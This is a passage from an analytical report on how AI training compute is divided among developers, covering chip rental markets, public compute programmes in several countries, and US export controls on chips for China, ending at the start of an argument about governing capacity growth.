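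### How much the leading developers use

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent. The laboratories inside Google and Meta added roughly 15 per cent, on the guess that each used half of its parent's chips. The five best-supplied developers therefore probably used less than half of the total.

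The table uses Epoch AI's newer estimates, from September. Its last two columns show those estimates divided by the number of chips in operation, which is 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes three months after sale and 12 million if it takes six.

| Developer | Median, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
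| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |
| **Total** | **6.13** | | **38%** | **51%** |

"Under half" is therefore likely but not certain.

The estimate of OpenAI's compute is among the best supported. The company disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it rented, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from this power by assuming a mix of chip models, and gets a similar answer from OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing. If the disclosed power included cooling and other overheads, OpenAI's true compute would be up to 30 per cent lower than the estimate. The evidence on Anthropic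 includes an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the intervals come from a program that draws each uncertain input many times from a range of plausible values and records the spread of the results. Setting those ranges involves some guesswork. The estimates leave out chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI says that including them could change the two developers' figures by 10 to 25 per cent.

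OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's. If the world's working capacity tripled to 16 million H100-equivalents during 2025, it grew by about 10.7 million, of which OpenAI obtained about 1.4 million (13 per cent) and others obtained the rest.

That leaves between 6 and 10 million H100-equivalents outside the five leading developers. At about 5,200 H100s per run, that is enough for more than a thousand simultaneous ninety-day runs of 10^25 FLOP. Only a dozen or so developers were above the fixed threshold, and a worldwide shortage of chips was evidently not the reason. The owners of the other chips were using them for different purposes, such as recommending Instagram videos, or had promised them to other customers. How many chips went to would-be developers is unknown, since Epoch AI has no full breakdown even of who owns the chips outside the largest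 companies.

### If the leaders keep outgrowing the market

Epoch AI illustrates what could happen next with a deliberately simple example. Suppose the two leading developers together use 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world's total triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles after about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five years. The table shows the calculation, starting from a world total of 100.

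| Year | World | Two leaders | Everyone else | Leaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% |

Even as the leaders take nearly all the new compute, everyone else's still grows 48-fold in five years. That would leave room for many more developers above a fixed compute threshold.

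If the frontier is defined relative to the leaders, the number of other developers that could reach it can fall even as total compute grows. Suppose the two leaders have equal compute, and another developer needs a tenth of one leader's total to train a model a tenth as large. At the start, each leader has 10 units, and the other 80 units could supply at most 80 developers with one unit each. After five years, each leader has 10,240 units, another developer needs 1,024, and the remaining 3,820 units could supply at most three such developers.

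The example can't continue beyond 5.6 years, because the leaders would then need more than the world's entire supply. If all five leading developers grew fourfold a year from their present joint share of 38 to 51 per cent, they would reach that point in two to three years. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's capacity, and the gap between them and the rest would stop widening. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

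When Epoch AI wrote, the leaders' plans fitted the first years of the example fairly well. OpenAI intended to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending, while the large cloud companies were raising capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Much of the remaining capacity is under long contracts, so the leaders would often have to buy out the current users, which could be very expensive.

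### Long contracts, deposits and guarantors

Companies that rent out chips by the hour seldom change their prices, so when demand jumps, they run out of chips before they raise the price. SemiAnalysis's broader index of H100 prices was $2.80 in both November 2025 and March 2026, although no on-demand chips were left by March. A newcomer who looked only at the index would have missed the shortage.

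SemiAnalysis divides the market by contract length. Rentals of under three months are often a provider's leftover capacity. Contracts of one to three years go to smaller laboratories and companies that build AI products. Leases of four or five years go mostly to the leading laboratories, which take clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

In early 2026 the leading laboratories also bought capacity in the middle of the market, and they renewed their leases on old H100s, which kept those chips off the market. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open until August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none available. Some large providers stopped renting single servers of eight chips. A few years earlier, a customer could often rent hundreds or even a thousand chips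 for weeks at a few days' notice.

Sellers also changed their terms. CoreWeave raised its minimum contract for smaller customers from one year to three. According to the Journal, cloud companies often ask start-ups for as much as 30 per cent of the cost in advance, and sometimes for a guarantor. The next table shows how these terms affect the cost of training at $2.40 an hour, the middle of the range for one-year contracts in April 2026. The second column is for a run with a tenth of the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known run.

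| | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100s needed for ninety days | 5,200 | 26,000 |
| Rent for ninety days | $27 million | $135 million |
| Rent for one year | $109 million | $547 million |
| Rent for three years | $328 million | $1.6 billion |
| 30 per cent of three years' rent | $98 million | $490 million |

The deposit on a three-year contract is more than three times the rent for the ninety-day run, though the price for three years may differ somewhat from the price for one. A serious developer would use some of the extra time, since trial runs and other research take several times as much compute as the final run. But it has to find someone who will bear the risk that its model fails while the rent is still due.

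Sellers prefer these terms because long contracts back the loans that pay for the chips, and one large deal takes less work than dozens of small ones. Sometimes a company such as Microsoft signs the lease and lets a laboratory use the chips, so that the lender can rely on that company's credit.

Many customers want long contracts too. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that Neysa, a cloud company in Mumbai, rented out capacity mostly for six to twelve months two years ago. Some customers now sign for at least three years to protect themselves against shortages and higher prices. However, many investors in Indian start-ups refuse to pay for such commitments while models change so fast.

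Money alone does not get a company chips quickly. Juspay, an Indian payments company that runs open-weight models on its own chips, told reporters that it wished it could spend more and that suppliers had promised delivery in three to six months. Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026) found the same complaint among start-ups with plenty of free cloud credit. Juspay adapts and uses models, so its troubles are better evidence about access to chips in general than about the number of developers.

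The Journal's examples are more relevant to the question. Arcee, a small American developer of open-weight models, had a deal with one partner for both money and chips, but lost it when the partner's data centre was delayed. Nick Frosst, a founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that suppliers often cancel capacity or build much less than they announced. In 2025 a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 chips for two months and could not find a suitable contract. At about $2 per chip-hour, the rent would have been roughly $350,000, a small sum for a start-up with investors. If the chips were H100s, the run would have used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixty-fifth of the EU's threshold.

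Employees of the richest companies also have to wait for compute. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

### The lease of Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic, which was growing so fast that its service kept failing, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Epoch AI put the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025. The agreement later grew, and Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's compute through 2029, according to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month under a separate deal.

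Colossus 1 could run almost sixty 10^25 FLOP training runs at once. When it came on the market, a company already among the five largest users took all of it, and SpaceX gained a reason to rent out chips instead of training on them. Musk has reportedly told his engineers to put revenue per chip ahead of test scores. If SpaceXAI fell out of the relative frontier as a result, new supply and a busy rental market would have reduced the number of frontier developers. That has not happened yet, since SpaceX also planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

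Sellers give large customers more flexible terms and lower prices. After an initial fixed period, Anthropic and Google can cancel with ninety days' notice, while a start-up buying elsewhere signs for three years. In late November 2026, SpaceX cut its hourly price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15 or more to between $10 and $12, which Sen describes as closer to what its largest customers were already paying. If the bulk price was in that range, small customers had been paying 25 to 55 per cent more for the same chips. A difference that large can push a follower out of the relative frontier.

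### New laboratories and their suppliers

Some newcomers do get chips. Jeff Dean, formerly Alphabet's chief scientist, co-founded the laboratory Discovery Loop in 2026 with backing from Radical Ventures, a venture-capital firm. A small team at Radical tracks available chips, compares contract terms and introduces the firm's companies to providers. David Katz, who leads the team, says it has negotiated compute deals worth billions of dollars over five years. He sometimes tells a provider about a start-up before Radical has decided to invest, to make sure capacity will be available if it does.

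Other investors reserve clusters and rent them to their companies, or act as guarantors. Y Combinator opened a cluster for its start-ups in July 2026. These arrangements address the right problem, because they replace the credit record that a new company lacks. Most are small, though, and they help the companies that investors already favour.

Several specialised cloud companies, which buy chips to rent them out, have grown very large, but mostly by serving the same few customers rather than everyone else. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Microsoft accounted for 67 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and that CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for 40 per cent in the first half of 2026. The decline may mean that more customers are getting chips, or only that Meta and other giants have joined Microsoft. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a personal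 newsletter that draws on press reports, describes banks preparing to lend CoreWeave $4.5 billion on the basis of a contract with Meta.

Smaller firms also try to do without the cloud companies. San Francisco Compute sends its chief technology officer around the world to look for spare chips. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that some firms that had always resold rented capacity were starting to buy hardware. These firms run other people's models, so their purchases add companies that host models rather than companies that develop them.

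Discovery Loop and similar laboratories are the best evidence that a newcomer can still get enough chips for a large training run, though it is unclear whether any of them has. Their founders are also among the most famous people in the field, and an unknown team with equally good ideas would have a much harder time getting them.

### The first signs of a surplus

In November 2026 the market seemed to turn. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden overhang of supply. Estimates of the fall in price vary widely:

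- One executive at a company that runs AI models said that multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks.
- Eugene Cheah of Featherless AI had just agreed leases on Blackwell chips at up to 20 per cent below October's average.
- Ornn, a firm that tracks prices, recorded a fall of 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November in the hourly price of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip.

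These figures come from NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which also mentions an event for trading chip contracts where 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent to buy.

Some of the sellers were AI companies that had rented too much capacity. A broker told The Information that one well-known start-up was reselling spare capacity even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*. World Journal also cites an early December TechCrunch report in which three price trackers said rental prices had held fairly steady. On that view, some companies held chips that others needed, and total demand had not collapsed. But the trackers' data come mostly from specialised clouds and miss much of what the largest companies do. Mint reported the same month that Indian customers were paying 50 to 70 per cent more to renew one-year H100 contracts,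 so a few weeks of falling prices had not undone the year's rise.

Cluster size may explain part of the disagreement. tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports Musk saying that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and for work that doesn't need a fast network, while large, well-connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk sells large clusters, so he has an interest in saying this. If he is right, the lower rents help developers train models up to roughly the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since 5,000 H100s can perform just under that much computation in ninety days and 5,000 newer chips can do more. They would not help a developer trying to reach the relative frontier.

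One large block of capacity did become available. Anthropic reportedly declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which compute as fast as H100s and have more memory, and SpaceX offered them from early 2027 at around $5 per GPU-hour. Renting that cluster for 90 days would cost about $540 million and provide almost 10^26 FLOP, about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. Who rents it will be limited but unusually direct evidence of whether spare capacity brings in a new developer.

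### Training pooled over the internet

If small blocks of chips get cheaper while large clusters do not, a developer might try to join many small blocks together. In an ordinary cluster, the chips exchange results after every training step, over connections far faster than the internet. Pooled training reduces this traffic by having each group of chips train its own copy of the model for a hundred steps or so. The groups then combine their changes and start again from the same point. A developer using this method does not need a single large data centre, and perhaps does not need a three-year contract either.

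Pooled training runs have been small by frontier standards. INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained in late 2024, ran on as many as fourteen servers at a time across three continents. It had 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, its training took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about one eight-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. A pooled run with a hundred times as much compute would still be below 10^25 FLOP.

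Pooling would also add fewer developers than participants, because organisations that train one model together count as a single actor. It would help entry mainly by giving groups without a large cluster another way to assemble the chips, but for now the models it produces are far below either frontier.

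## Government programmes and export controls as tests

Cloud companies allocate chips to the customers who can pay most and commit for longest, while governments choose on other grounds. Since 2022, several governments have supplied chips to domestic developers, and the United States has tried to keep them from developers in China. If compute is the main thing newcomers lack, public programmes should create developers and export controls should leave China with fewer. The evidence does not fit these predictions neatly. Public programmes have paid for several models trained from scratch, but none of the runs examined here is known to have reached the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under the controls, the number of Chinese developers known to be above that threshold rose from none to three.

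### What public compute has trained

The French government funded the Jean Zay supercomputer. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, used it for three and a half months to train the open-weight language model BLOOM (*BLOOM*, 2022). The model has 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest run until then, for Google's PaLM, had used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts BLOOM within a factor of ten and so in the relative frontier.

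Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), its launch triggered the decision to train a Swiss model, Apertus, as a test of whether a public computer could handle work on that scale. This is induced demand in the strict sense, on the extensive margin, because new capacity led an organisation to train a large model it probably would not have trained otherwise. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The whole of Alps could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days, but research groups in many fields share it, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

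The South Korean government began a contest among five teams of AI model developers in 2025. It drops some teams after each round and plans to end with two. Each team could use 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half. An official quoted in Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정* (2026) put the cost of 1,000 chips for six months at about 40 billion won a team. A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak speed of an H100. At a quarter of that peak, 768 of them perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP in half a year, and 1,000 perform 9 × 10^24. At that rate, a team with no other chips could not have trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in either half-year, even if it had run no experiments. Large companies such as SK Telecom can add their own chips, so their models may have used more.

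According to The Indian Express' *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (2026), India pays part of the rent on chips that private companies own. Users pay around ₹65 per chip-hour, less than a dollar. The programme, the IndiaAI Mission, had signed up more than 45,000 chips by June 2026. The chip count is a poor measure of how much computation the programme supports. *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, puts the total approved for all 237 projects at 9.3 million chip-hours, which 45,000 chips would supply in under nine days. If every one of those hours were on an H100 running at a quarter of its peak, the projects together could perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than one training run at the EU's threshold.

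The Indian models are correspondingly small. Sarvam AI has trained one with 105 billion parameters. In November 2026 the government unveiled EKA-1, by the Bengaluru company Socket AI. It has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). That implies at most 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, and less if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

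The European Union's 19 "AI factories" offer companies and researchers time on public supercomputers. Mistral, the only European developer known to have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, did so in 2024, before the AI factories opened. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven larger sites, called gigafactories. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports up to €10 billion in public money and hopes of at least €20 billion from investors. However, Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion is committed. The EU's share of the first phase is up to €100 million for each of four projects and up to €200 million for each of three, which adds up to the same sum.

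The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites must open within eighteen months of the contracts being signed. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that the larger sites must eventually hold at least four times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory. If that means JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 GH200s, each larger site would have some 96,000 chips. At an H100's speed, those chips could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in ninety days, and newer chips could perform several times more. One developer would need the whole site to use that much compute in that time, but the Commission wants businesses of all sizes, universities and public authorities to share it.

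The table compares these programmes with the largest known training run at the time. Since July 2025, that has been Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Any larger undisclosed run would make the fractions in the last column smaller.

| Programme | Chips or money | Recipients | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Fraction of largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, France, 2022 | 384 Nvidia A100s for 3.5 months | BigScience | BLOOM | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1/6 |
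| Alps, Switzerland, 2025 | Up to 4,096 GH200s | Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre | Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1/80 |
| South Korea's contest, 2026 | 768 B200s a team for half a year | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif | K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2, Solar Open2, Motif 3 | Up to 7 × 10^24 each on public chips | Up to 1/70 on public chips |
| IndiaAI Mission, 2026 | 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects | Government bodies, start-ups, researchers; Socket AI for the model shown | EKA-1 | Up to 1.2 × 10^24 | Up to 1/400 |
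| EU gigafactories, planned | Up to €10 billion of public money | To be chosen in 2027 | None yet | – | – |

Apertus used sixteen times as much compute as BLOOM but was much further from the largest training run of its time than BLOOM had been, because the leading developers had increased their compute two-hundredfold in three years. To keep a developer at the relative frontier, a public programme would have had to increase its compute at the same pace.

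### Developers, single models and users

BigScience brought people together to train one very large model, BLOOM, published it with an account of how they had made it, and did not become a permanent developer. The Swiss institutions may become permanent developers, since they still have the Alps supercomputer and can train a successor to Apertus without finding an investor. They also made Apertus fully open so that institutions without the means to train a model could adopt parts of it, which increases the number of actors adapting existing models.

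In South Korea, the government chose largely among established developers. LG, SK Telecom and Naver had all trained language models before the contest. The government also considered factors other than capability. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reports that the government eliminated Naver's team in January 2026 amid allegations that the team relied on foreign technology. In August it dropped Motif, a start-up that had entered through an extra selection round. Motif had the best benchmark results of the four remaining teams but the lowest marks from experts and users.

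Motif's elimination weakens one of the programme's best results, a smaller gap between the best Korean model and the best in the world. 이 reports in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* that the gap on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, narrowed from 19 points in January to 16 in August, when the best Korean model was Motif's.

It also lets researchers compare two similar developers. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) reports that Motif scored 65.8 points and LG, the lowest-ranked survivor, scored 69.0. Developers with such close scores should have had fairly similar prospects, but of the two, only LG will get 1,000 more chips. Motif says it will keep developing frontier models. If it is still training models as large as LG's in two years, the public chips probably mattered little. However, one pair of companies is limited evidence,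 and LG has a conglomerate behind it.

Much of India's support reaches organisations that will never train a large model from scratch. Of the first 190 projects the government approved, 78 belonged to government entities, 76 to start-ups and small firms, and 36 to researchers and students (TelecomTalk, *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026). Singh, in *India's AI compute race*, reports that many Indian start-ups use chips to adapt open models for commercial products. Cheaper chips do little to change this, because these companies don't need a model of their own.

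Sarvam is the Indian company that looks most likely to keep developing its own models. It attracted $300 million in funding at a valuation of $1.5 billion, and the state may take 1 to 2 per cent of the company in return for the subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Yet in November 2026 Sarvam announced that it would also run other developers' open-weight models for customers, including several Chinese models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, criticise government policy for backing chosen companies without building the industry around them. Serving other developers' models could pay for Sarvam's next training run, or it could prove a better business than training.

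A state that funds a national model often creates customers for it as well. The judges in South Korea's programme gave marks for practical use and the spread of AI through industry, and SK Telecom scored well partly because it had put its model into services for defence, manufacturing and law. If SK Telecom is still training models in 2030, it may be because of the chips or because public bodies and Korean companies wanted a domestic supplier. The programme supports both compute supply and domestic demand, so its results can't separate their effects.

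### Restricting chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, has changed its rules on AI chips for China repeatedly, and not always in the same direction:

- *October 2022.* BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, modified chips that it could legally sell there.
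- *October 2023.* A second rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), ended those sales after about a year.
- *December 2024.* BIS extended its controls to more products that foreign companies make with American technology.
- *January 2025.* The outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exemptions for certain allies and small orders. The Trump administration did not enforce it.
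- *January 2026.* BIS began to consider sales of the H200 to China case by case. The Federal Register gives one condition: shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to American customers.
- *November 2026.* BIS restricted remote access to chips in foreign data centres and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes Washington's signals in early 2026 as mixed, since BIS was reopening H200 sales while Congress considered restricting cloud access. A researcher studying the effect of export controls therefore has several different policies to examine, some of which lasted only a year.

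The newest rule closes a large gap, which was that Chinese companies could often rent abroad the chips they could not buy. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the limit can also apply across linked data centres and to chips already installed. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at about 760 H100s. That many chips perform roughly 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days, a seventh of the EU's threshold, so the limit should affect every serious developer. The rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States or chips used only to run commercial recommendation systems.

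### More developers, further from the largest run

No Chinese developer is known to have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP before 2024. Z.ai (Zhipu) and ByteDance did so that year, and Huawei followed in 2025. Three Chinese developers (Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba) were at the relative frontier at the end of 2024, but none were by mid-2025, after xAI's Grok-3 had raised the cut-off.

Others have become prominent since, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the phone maker Xiaomi. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest open-weight model in the world and topped a coding leaderboard ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Information. But *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) mentions a joint American and British assessment that found it significantly below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. *China's AI runs on American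 chips*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

The training runs behind these models appear modest by comparison. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that he put the cost of some of the clusters at $200 million to $300 million, at about $70,000 a chip, which implies 2,900 to 4,300 chips. Running at a quarter of their peak speed over two to three months, that many chips would perform between 0.8 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A lower-precision number format could double that. The runs would then be close to the fixed threshold or somewhat above it, but all would have used less than a tenth of Grok 4's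 training compute. The number of Chinese developers at the frontier thus grew when measured by the fixed threshold, but fell to zero when measured relative to the largest training runs.

### Where the chips came from

Stockpiled chips explain part of the early record. In testimony to a US House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen put Nvidia's sales to China at over $9 billion in the year when the A800 and H800 could legally be sold there. DeepSeek says it used H800s for its 2024 V3 model. Allen adds that the company would have had reason to hide any H100s, because disclosing them would have meant admitting to a breach of US law.

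Old stock cannot account for the newest models if DePue is right about which chips their developers used. Before training starts, a program fills a model with random numbers, in an order that depends on how many processing units the chip has. Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200, have 132, while Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Some of the starting values survive training almost unchanged. DePue searched for the combination of random seed and chip that would reproduce them, and concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had started six recent models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell in China.

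The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a real Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers and an H100 could not. But a developer could start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another. No outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that the traces do not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the rules.

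A Chinese developer could get Blackwell chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad, and there is evidence of both. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how DeepSeek had obtained them.

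ChinaTalk estimates that rented capacity made up a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of what its developers could use for frontier training. The latter amounts to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative. Most of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in Johor, Malaysia. Renting abroad was mostly legal at the time, so, unlike smuggling, much of this supply reflects how BIS wrote its rules rather than how well it enforced them.

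Domestic chips have contributed less to training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that developers used Western hardware to train over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024. In *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), Epoch AI guessed that Chinese laboratories often run models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large models on them. Z.ai, though, trained an image model entirely on Chinese hardware, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on chips it developed itself. The larger problem is low production volume. Epoch AI estimates, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will together have less than 4 per cent of the processing power of those Nvidia ships.

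Even so, domestic chips help indirectly, because every chip that serves customers leaves a better one free for training.

### Needing fewer chips

A developer can also make up for missing chips with better methods. China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Training a model that used all of them would take about 33 times as much computation per token. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the controls encouraged such innovation by making Chinese laboratories afraid of being cut off. The controls may have had this effect, but developers with plenty of chips also build models this way because it saves money.

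The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives more weight to distillation. According to Heffernan's summary of its analysis, the United States has about sixteen times as much training compute as China, which should put American models 13 months ahead. Chinese developers recover roughly half of that lead by distilling American models. The 13-month estimate is close to what the growth rates of Gundlach and colleagues imply: a leading developer's effective compute grows about fourteenfold a year, so it grows sixteenfold in a little over twelve months.

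The share the institute attributes to distillation is harder to accept, because better methods, or chips that the estimates miss, would also shorten the lag. If the true compute advantage were fourfold, the same arithmetic would give a lag of about six months without any distillation. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026 by two separate methods, but claimed only that the figure was within an order of magnitude. An error of a factor of four, well within that margin, would be enough to cut the gap from sixteenfold to fourfold. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the company behind the coding leaderboard, told The Information that Kimi K3 suggests Chinese laboratories might simply be very good at developing models.

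### What developers say, and the missing comparison

Chinese developers still behave as though they need more advanced chips, despite gains in efficiency. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The chips would have given them about as much compute as Chinese companies rent abroad in total. Applications on this scale are fairly persuasive evidence of a shortage, since the buyers would have had to pay for the chips. Complaints alone are weaker evidence, because a company that wants the rules relaxed has reason to make them.

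Without the controls, China would probably still have been some way behind. Heffernan cites projections that the largest American cloud and internet companies would spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. The American figure is about 7.5 times as large, while the estimated gap in training compute is sixteenfold. Lower spending may therefore explain part of the compute gap, and restricted access to chips may explain the rest. The comparison is crude, because Chinese companies might have spent more if they had been free to buy the best chips.

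Changes in the number of developers are even harder to attribute to the controls. BIS issued its first rule in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Investment in language models then soared in most countries that could build them, so the growth in the number of Chinese developers since then may only show that enthusiasm outweighed the restrictions. Without the controls, ten Chinese developers might have trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP, or ByteDance and Alibaba might have bought so many chips that smaller companies gave up.

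The November 2026 rule may allow a better comparison, because Chinese developers do not all depend on the same chips. DePue found only Hopper traces in the latest models he examined from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group should lose more ground than these five if BIS enforces the rule and if they rented their Blackwell chips. In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops puts the country's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Chinese companies might respond by renting compute in Virginia, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all.

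## What the evidence implies for governing the growth of capacity

Governments could slow the growth of computing capacity by limiting new data centres, chip sales or the size of training runs. One argument for doing so is about the number of developers, and it has four steps:

1. More capacity makes training cheaper.
2. Cheaper training brings dangerous capabilities within reach of more actors.
3. More actors make accidents likelier and push developers to race.
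4. Slower growth in capacity therefore reduces the risk.

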